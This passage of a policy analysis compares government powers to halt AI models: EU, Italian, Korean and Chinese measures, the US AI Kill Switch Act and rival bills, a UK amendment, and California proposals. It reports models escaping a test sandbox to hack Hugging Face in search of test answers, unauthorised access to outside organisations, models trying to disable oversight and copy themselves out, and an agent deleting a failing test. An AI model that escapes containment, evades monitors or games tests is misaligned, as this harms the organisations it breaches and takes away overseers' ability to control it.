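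A recall also might not stop a company from using the model itself, and the incidents that have most worried the Commission did not involve ordinary customers. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Withdrawing a product from European customers would not stop an agent that had escaped from a laboratory. The AI Office asked both companies for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. One likely difficulty is that it excludes testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

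The Commission is not known to have gone further than requesting information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that would evaluate a suspect model had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

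### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It used Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority temporarily limit or ban data processing. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response.

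The order did not mention switching off a model, but ChatGPT can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked visitors whose internet addresses were in Italy. Users could get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks rose.

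On 11 April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to that use and ask users to confirm their age. Most of the changes were due by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline. The conditions allowed OpenAI to restore its service before a final ruling, though other parts of the case continued for much longer.

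DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked it how it handled Italians' data and gave it 20 days to answer. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores within a day or so. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, again with immediate effect.

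Removing the app stopped most new downloads, but people who already had it could keep using it, and the website was still reachable from Italy in the days after the order. The Garante had addressed the order to companies in China that denied its authority, and it could not carry out the block itself. An authority in this position needs help from app stores or internet providers, which can make a service harder to reach but cannot turn it off. British critics object that models hosted abroad would pose a similar problem.

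The ChatGPT order would also be harder to repeat. In 2023 OpenAI had no headquarters in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users, so the Irish authority now normally takes the lead under the GDPR. Another country's authority can still act alone in an emergency, but its order can last no more than three months.

### South Korea and China

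South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Perez describes a power to stop a system when harm to people's lives or bodies is imminent. The Act also lets the science minister order an AI business to stop or correct a violation found in an investigation. These orders can bind both developers and companies that build services on their models. The maximum fine for ignoring one is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is a small sum for a large developer. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. There is no well-known case of a halt under the Act.

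South Korea's best-known AI suspension came earlier, in February 2025, when DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app there on the advice of the country's privacy regulator, without a formal order. DeepSeek resumed downloads in late April after making changes. As in Italy, people who already had the app could keep using it.

China's interim measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a provider breaks them and no other law sets the penalty, regulators can warn it or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the violation is serious. Providers must also stop illegal content and suspend or cut off users who break the law. In 2024, officials in Chongqing's Nanchuan district made an AI writing website suspend its writing function for 15 days.

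Under the Chinese measures, the internet regulator can tell other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them at the network. This avoids the problem Italy had with DeepSeek, because the state already runs an extensive internet censorship system and doesn't need the provider's cooperation. Few democracies would want to build such a system to enforce AI rules.

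### Slow procedures and emergency orders

The case for the EU's slower procedure is that a mistaken halt is expensive, since thousands of businesses may depend on a model, and an early report of a danger may turn out to be exaggerated. An evaluation gives officials time to find a narrower remedy and identifies what the provider has to fix, which Anthropic did not know in June 2026. The EU's safeguard procedure also makes it harder for one country to use safety as an excuse to keep out a foreign competitor.

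However, some harms happen in far less than 15 working days. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, and an AI agent with access to many accounts could spread damage just as quickly. Delay can also make an order useless, for example if a provider publishes a dangerous model's weights before the deadline.

Italy's handling of ChatGPT combined the two approaches reasonably well. The Garante acted at once, published its conditions within two weeks and let the service return when OpenAI had met the most urgent ones. OpenAI cooperated. The Garante feared harm to privacy, so a few users getting around the block with VPNs did not defeat the order's purpose. They might if a model could help someone build a weapon, because one determined user would be enough to cause harm.

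## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government act before hearing a company's objections, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. It addresses six of the eight parts of a halt order, but sets no deadline for the halt and no rules for ending it. Its sponsors say it would deal with two recent incidents, the June 2026 halt of Anthropic's models and a hack by OpenAI's models in July, but the text might not have applied to either.

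### Which companies and models

The bill applies to any AI system whose developer used computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, even if the developer owns its data centres and paid less. If cloud prices fall, a model just above the threshold one year could drop below it the next.

A company must meet three conditions before the bill binds it:

- It operates such a system, or a product that contains one.
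- It offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A cloud company that resells a developer's models could meet all three. The government could then send orders to the developer and its resellers, whereas the June order bound only Anthropic.

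The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up that earned nothing in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 would have no duties until 2029. A developer that only publishes its weights for download probably falls outside the bill, because a download is not a hosted service. The bill also exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update the definitions of the companies and the technology within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, and could use these updates to close some of the gaps. An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, objects that this gives the agency too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of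 danger. A small, cheap model can indeed be good at hacking, but the two numbers let a company work out in advance whether the law applies to it.

### What a company must be able to do

CISA would have to write rules requiring each company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output
- end users' access to the technology
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security considers risky
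- shut the technology down.

Suspending one account or pattern of use would do most to prevent unnecessary harm, because everyone else could keep working. It also has the lowest threshold, which is a risk that someone will break the company's own terms of service. The bill does not explain how shutting down a technology differs from stopping inference. The difference might be the agent software and tools around the model, which can keep running after the model stops.

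When it writes the rules, CISA must consider a graduated set of measures. A company might first slow the model down or give it less computing power, then disable one capability, then suspend the whole model. It might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. Because CISA only has to consider these things, it could lawfully require an off switch without requiring a fallback for the hospitals that depend on the model.

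US stock exchanges have to practise their trading halts, but the bill doesn't expressly require AI companies to test their shutdown mechanisms, so a company could go years without learning that its mechanism doesn't work.

### When the government could order a halt

The Secretary, acting through CISA's director, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

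1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
2. The technology does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The technology conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

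The fourth kind is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The bill requires the government's response to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so an official could hardly justify shutting down a whole model over one deleted test. An administration that wanted to shut down a model could still probably find an incident to use as a pretext.

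The trigger is also narrow because the incident must already have happened. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text, strong evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon would not be enough. The bill might therefore not have applied to Anthropic's models in June, when officials feared what hackers could do with a jailbreak.

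Once it receives an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the model did. It must notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this itself. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and allows a restart, but it also means a dangerous model continues to exist.

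Suppose the department issues an order at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the company asks at the last moment, the Secretary has until the following Monday to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't answer by then, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington until 30 April, but the court has no deadline for a ruling.

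This is faster than anything in the EU's AI Act, and the company can go to court, an option the June order did not mention. But the department that issues an order also decides the first appeal, much as Indian officials review their own government's shutdowns.

### Would the Hugging Face hack have counted?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack in a sandbox, a closed test environment with just enough internet access to download software tools. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

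The models were loose on the internet for four days. An opinion article on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), reports that the models used exposed logins to get into at least four other services and targeted a customer of another AI company. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases since April in which its models had accessed outside companies without authorisation. A contractor had mistakenly left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, so they had not needed to break out.

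The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical hack would not appear to trigger the emergency power, and CyberScoop makes the same criticism. OpenAI could already use its own account of the hack to argue that the exclusion applies. In a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), it said the hack happened "during an internal evaluation".

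The government could reasonably reply that the exclusion stopped applying when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which need not take place in a controlled environment, so a court could decide either way.

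CISA could not easily settle this with a rule. Roll Call reports that the agency would decide which incidents count, but under the bill's text it would update only the definitions of companies and technology. Congress could fix the problem by excluding an incident only if its effects stay inside the test environment. Developers could then still provoke dangerous behaviour there, which is the purpose of such tests.

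It is unclear whether the bill covers OpenAI's unreleased model. The bill applies to a company that operates a covered technology, makes "such technology" available to others and earns $500 million from it. If "such technology" means the company's covered systems in general, OpenAI qualifies through its public models, and its internal models fall under the same duties. If it means each model separately, an internal model is exempt because nobody outside the company uses it or pays for it. A company that kept all its models for its own use would be exempt under either reading. This gap would be serious because developers test their newest and least understood models internally first.

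The emergency power might not have helped much even if it had applied. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and OpenAI's models were loose for only four days. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report within seven days, which would still have been too slow. Only the company is likely to know about such an incident in time, so a working switch inside the company would matter more than the government's right to order its use.

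### Deadlines, expiry and restart

The bill sets no deadline for stopping inference. Its phrase "as soon as practicable" grammatically applies only to preserving the weights, notifying users and confirming compliance. The Secretary could presumably write a deadline into each order. But without a standard in the law, a company doesn't know how fast a shutdown to design for, and it might learn during an emergency that officials expect a halt within ten minutes when its engineers need four hours.

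CISA must issue binding rules within 90 days of enactment but has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies could therefore spend three months under a legal duty before the agency published its advice on how to meet it. The reverse order would make more sense, since engineers could then test the standards before anyone faced a fine.

An order would last until the Secretary lifted it. The SEC must stop or find another legal basis after ten days, but under H.R. 9917 the government could keep an order in force by doing nothing. The bill also does not specify what a company must prove to bring its model back. Anthropic took more than two weeks to build and test the safeguard that preceded Fable 5's return, so under the bill's 48-hour limit on petitions, a company in the same position could not use its petition to show that it had fixed the fault. Once it had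 a fix, it would have no formal way to ask the Secretary for a restart.

The bill does not specify how companies would check that an order is genuine. CISA could have a single office authenticate every order, as the government does for mobile network shutdowns.

### Fines

Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. These maximums are the same for every company, so their effect depends heavily on the company's size. The table compares a company at the bill's revenue threshold with one a hundred times larger.

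| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $2 million fine as a share of daily revenue | $20 million fine as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 146% | 1,460% |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 1.5% | 14.6% |

After defying the order for 25 days, the smaller company would owe $500 million, its whole annual revenue. The larger one might find it cheaper to pay the maximum fine than to obey and lose the sales if the halted model brought in more than $20 million a day, or about 15% of the company's revenue.

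Setting the fine as a percentage of revenue would avoid this. The EU's AI Office can charge companies 5% of daily turnover for ignoring some corrective orders. At that rate, the larger company would owe about $6.8 million a day and the smaller one about $68,000. That is too low to deter a company from keeping a profitable model running, but Congress could choose a higher rate.

Few large companies would decide whether to comply based on the fine alone. The department can ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that then disobeyed a judge would risk much more than $20 million a day. But lawsuits take time, and the department cannot fine a company without first giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

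The bill also excuses a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a software bug prevented a shutdown, the company could argue that it had not broken the law as long as it fixed the bug in that time, though Congress probably had paperwork and minor faults in mind.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters note that no US law requires the largest developers to be able to switch off their own models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, calls this a gap that Congress should close before a crisis. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that businesses will trust AI with more important work if they know someone can stop it. Lieu's office also says that 86% of voters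 in an AI Policy Institute poll favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result supports requiring developers to have a switch, but it is weaker evidence that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, the legal scholars Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who can order a shutdown, what would be shut off, and when a shutdown is justified. H.R. 9917 is clearer on the first question than on the other two.

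The bill names the person who decides, but that person and both of the officials he or she must consult serve the president. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, considers this the catch in the bill, because the Trump administration would be using the switch. A supporter can reply that the administration halted Anthropic's models in June without any such law, and that the bill would at least add a defined trigger, a report to Congress and a path to court. This is a good argument for having rules, but the bill would not remove the older power, so an administration could avoid the new conditions by sending another export control letter.

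An order could clearly cover a model on its developer's own servers. It is less clear whether the developer would also have to stop a copy that a bank runs under licence, or a later version trained from the same weights. The damage threshold for ordering a halt, ten deaths or $100 million, is reasonably precise, but the definition of loss of control is loose enough to make that threshold redundant.

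CyberScoop objects to the bill mainly on security grounds, arguing that power grids and banks will come to depend on AI agents that an attacker could turn off all at once. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because Clipper threatened the secrecy of messages and a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

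The risk is real, but the bill adds less to it than the article suggests. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June, and so could an attacker who took over the provider's systems. Under the bill, the company would still carry out the shutdown, and officials would not be able to do it remotely. The bill would be much more dangerous if CISA's rules required a separate channel through which the government could stop a model directly.

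CyberScoop also argues that foreign governments will avoid American agents with a compulsory off switch. But they have the same reason to worry without the bill, because the June order cut off users in Europe overnight. A published procedure might reassure them a little, although they would have no right to challenge an order.

Other critics doubt that the switch would work when needed. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it, a scenario the article treats as science fiction. If it did happen, an off switch that ran on the same servers would be useless. The bill does not require the shutdown mechanism to be independent of the model it controls, though such a requirement could meet this objection.

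Ibrahim (2026) warns in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI* that the act could seriously harm competition and security. The $500 million threshold exempts most small developers, but their products may still depend on a larger company's model that the government could halt.

### Rival proposals

By early December Congress was considering several other proposals for stopping a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most ambitious: the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

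| Proposal | Main sponsors | How a model could be stopped | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Homeland Security orders a halt after a covered incident | Introduced 23 July; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | The regulator refuses the approval a model needs before release | Introduced; not law |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | The government blocks a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards | Proposed; not law |
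| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | The government blocks a dangerous model or limits how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | None in public | The government shows a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic promised a revision after the leak |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senator John Kennedy | The company uses its own switch | A senator blocked fast passage on 16 September |

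Refusing to approve a model is much less disruptive than halting one that millions of people already use, because no customer has built anything on an unreleased model and no agent is partway through a payment with it. A licensing system like MONITOR's would therefore reduce the number of emergency halts, but it could not eliminate them, because some faults appear only after release. Officials would also have to decide whether to approve every advanced release, including the great majority that turn out to be harmless.

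Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This could help with incidents like the Hugging Face hack, since an on-site evaluator might hear about an escaped model long before a 15-day report arrived. Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after enactment.

Anthropic's draft is the most protective of developers. Politico published it on 16 October, after the company had been circulating it to lawmakers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by proving in court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that this could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now.

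A judge would be a strong check on political misuse, which Anthropic has particular reason to fear. Judges can also act within hours when necessary. The standard of proof is a harder problem, because evidence about a new model is usually incomplete and both "imminent" and "catastrophic" are hard to prove. Under this test, the government might well have lost in June, when it had shown Anthropic little evidence. It might also lose if the danger were real but no one could yet prove it. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting officials order a short halt immediately and requiring a judge's approval to extend it.

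### Where the bills stand

In September, Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. The bill would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and would leave its use to the company. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked quick passage but did not defeat the bill. He asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

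Two weeks later, a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). By then, Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

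The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any of these bills not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

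## Proposals in Britain and California

The main British proposal would let a minister order a data centre to shut down, or to shut down an AI system inside it. California's proposal would let the state order developers to stop their models. Many of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. Neither power was in force in early December 2026.

### New clause 12

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the British power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting essential services from cyberattacks. Eleven other MPs supported it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru. The campaign group Control AI also supported it, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

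Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, or new clause 12, would not create the power directly. It would allow the government to create it through regulations. A minister could then order a shutdown only in an "AI security or operational emergency", which requires reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. There is a security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system.
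2. An AI system in a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the AI was acting autonomously.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk. This means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services or critical infrastructure, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The clause is part of a cyber security bill, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model had also compromised a network. Like H.R. 9917, the American kill switch bill, the clause applies only after something has gone wrong.

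The clause also covers an AI system only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. Control AI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the amendment would help if the government believed someone was developing "super-intelligent AI" in Britain. That seems doubtful, because a developer would probably keep such a model to itself until it was finished, so the clause would probably not cover it during development.

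A minister who ordered a shutdown would have to report the reasons to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. This process is more public than India's review by senior civil servants, but the clause does not let Parliament cancel the order.

The regulations would also impose duties on data centres that train or run AI systems. Operators would have to:

- install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown
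- keep secure channels through which the minister can reach them
- hold regular emergency exercises
- report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before they reopen.

H.R. 9917 is vaguer on most of these points. A secure channel would help an operator tell a real order from a forged one, and the last duty gives it some idea of what it must do to restart. But the clause does not specify who decides whether the operator has done enough. It also sets no deadline for carrying out a shutdown and no limit on its length.

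Breaching these duties would be a criminal offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing or might be about to commit this offence, the regulations could let officials themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. Under H.R. 9917, only the company would operate the switch.

After officials took such a step, the government would have to give the operator written reasons and tell it about its right to go to the High Court. The court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. The text attaches this right to the enforcement powers and not to the original shutdown order, although Computer Weekly describes it as a way for data centres to challenge a shutdown. An operator that obeyed the order would probably have to use judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision, which rarely leads to compensation.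 It could therefore have a weaker claim than an operator that refused. The government could correct this when it wrote the regulations.

### When a data centre operator receives the order

Most proposals for halting AI address developers, who know which models they run and can usually stop one without stopping the others. Data centre operators may know much less about which models are running, depending on what they supply.

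| Arrangement | What the operator runs | Narrowest thing it can usually stop | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented space | The building, power, cooling and network connections | One tenant's equipment | What the tenant's computers are doing, and for whom |
| Cloud service | The computers as well | One customer's rented machines | Which model the customer has loaded |
| Developer's own data centre | Everything, including the model | One model | What customers' agents are doing elsewhere |

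Suppose 20 companies rent space in a building near London. One of them is a cloud company, and an AI developer rents computers from it. The minister orders the building's operator to shut down the developer's model. The operator has no contract with the developer and may not know that the developer uses computers in the building. The operator can ask the cloud company to stop the model, or it can cut the power to all the cloud company's equipment, which would also cut off that company's other customers. If the operator doesn't know which tenant to ask and fears prosecution, it may shut down the whole building.

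If one of the other 19 tenants holds a hospital's patient records, shutting down the building would disrupt an essential service, which is one of the harms the power is supposed to prevent. The clause doesn't require the minister to consider the other tenants, and it gives them no express right to go to court.

The duty to install equipment could solve part of this problem. The regulations could require each operator to keep a list of tenants that run AI systems and to have a separate power or network cut-off for each tenant. Like a drug company's distribution records, the list would help in an emergency only if the operator had kept it up to date.

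Sending the order to the data centre's operator has advantages. The operator is in Britain even if the developer is not, so the government avoids the problem Italy had with DeepSeek, whose companies denied that European law applied to them. The operator can also cut the power when the developer has lost control of its software. But a popular model usually runs in many data centres at once, and shutting one down may only move the work to another.

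### The objection that models run abroad

In early September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for a power to shut down dangerous AI systems, arguing that the country needed a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). This could mean switching off a whole data centre as a last resort (Antipov, 2026, *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр*).

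The government rejected the idea within days. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking models there would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. According to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government's opposition made the proposal unlikely to become law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence, agreed that a British switch would do little to protect people from systems built in the United States.

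How far this objection holds depends on where the model runs and what it is doing.

| Situation | What a British order could do |
|---|---|
| The model runs in Britain and is attacking British systems | Stop that copy, wherever the developer is based |
| The model runs abroad and gives harmful answers to people in Britain | Require the provider to block British users, some of whom will get around the block |
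| The model runs abroad and is attacking British systems | Very little without help from the provider or a foreign government |

The government's statement was about blocking access to models, which fits the second and third situations. New clause 12 covers data centres and best suits the first. A power that works only in the first situation could still be worth having, just as Germany's recall of valsartan protected German patients without removing the drug from other countries. But an attack can cross a border much more easily than a drug can. Since the most advanced developers are mostly American, the third situation should probably worry ministers most, and no British law on data centres can do much about it.

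The June 2026 halt showed the opposite problem. British users lost Anthropic's models because of a decision in Washington, so Britain could neither stop such a model everywhere nor keep it running at home. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. More computing power in Britain would help with both problems, because more of the models that British firms use could then run within the government's jurisdiction.

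On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Regulations would set out the details later, after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world.

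The amendment partly weakens the government's argument in September. If Britain can require a company in California to open its systems to inspectors, it can presumably also order that company to shut down a model. Either would be difficult to enforce, though a developer with British offices and customers would have a lot to lose by refusing. A clear advantage of inspection is that it could reveal a danger before a shutdown was needed.

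The House of Lords was due to vote on a shutdown power on 24 November. Even if the Lords voted in favour, the Commons, where the government has a large majority, would still have to agree to the change.

### SB 1047 and the copies nobody controls

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but it did not become law. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill mainly concerned models that cost more than $100 million to train.

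One of the main disputes was over the meaning of "full shutdown". In an early draft, the term covered the model and all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody or control of "a person". Critics feared that a developer that published its model's weights would have to be able to shut down other people's copies, which it can't do. In the final version, the term covered only the training of a model and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

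The change made the duty possible to meet, but a developer could have complied fully while thousands of other people kept running its published weights. The legislature could not easily have avoided this, because a duty to stop every copy would in effect have banned publishing the weights of large models, and many researchers and small companies rely on published weights.

SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that run large computing clusters. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the company would have needed to be able to shut down any computers the customer was using to train or run models. Sobel's clause has a similar aim, but the Californian bill would also have required companies to find out who such customers were and whether they intended to train a covered model. A company with that information could respond to an order much more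 precisely.

No official could have ordered an emergency halt under the bill. The state's attorney general could have gone to court for an injunction.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require an off switch.

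### California's 2026 recommendations

On 18 September 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to consult national experts and recommend changes to the law within two months. Some of the measures he asked about, including a kill switch, came from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

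The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. An independent organisation would regularly verify that the switch worked. The order did not ask whether the state should be able to use the switch. The recommendations, published on 18 November, would nevertheless give the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

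Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a narrower power than "kill switch" suggests. State officials could use it when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The company would get the first chance to act, which makes sense because its engineers know the system best. But a company that tries and fails to contain a model has not refused, and neither has one that hasn't noticed the problem. A law would need to set a deadline after which the state could step in anyway.

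Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models. The recommendations call for verified "risk-containment protocols", and Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that these would involve several layers of intervention instead of a single on-off switch. Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted in the article, compares the requirement to making businesses keep fire extinguishers. The comparison fits the duty to have a way to shut models down, but the state's power to order a shutdown is more like a fire marshal's power to close a building.

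The recommendations would also cut the time for reporting most serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and keep a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. OpenAI's models were loose for four days in July, so a 48-hour deadline could have brought in officials during the hack if OpenAI had noticed it by the second day. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline, because under SB 53 a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, which a hack usually does not. Newsom asked in his order for a definition that would cover the recent cases.

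Another recommendation would let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The limit would apply to work inside a company, before there was a product to withdraw.

The state still has to approve the organisations that would check the switches. Newsom's order gives the responsible agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for these independent verification organisations. If the legislature passed a shutdown law early that year, companies might not yet have anyone qualified to verify that they had complied. The verifiers' independence is also a concern. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The experts suggested that state officials could assign auditors to companies to reduce that pressure.

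The recommendations do not bind anyone until the legislature enacts them. A bill would have to name the official who can order a halt, set a standard of evidence and give the company a way to appeal. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published by Bureau of AI, a site on managing AI risks, criticises the Californian and federal proposals for undefined triggers and weak oversight. It argues that a shutdown power is of little use if nobody knows what evidence justifies it or has tested the procedure. The Commerce Department's order in June worked despite its vague trigger, but Anthropic found it hard to answer.

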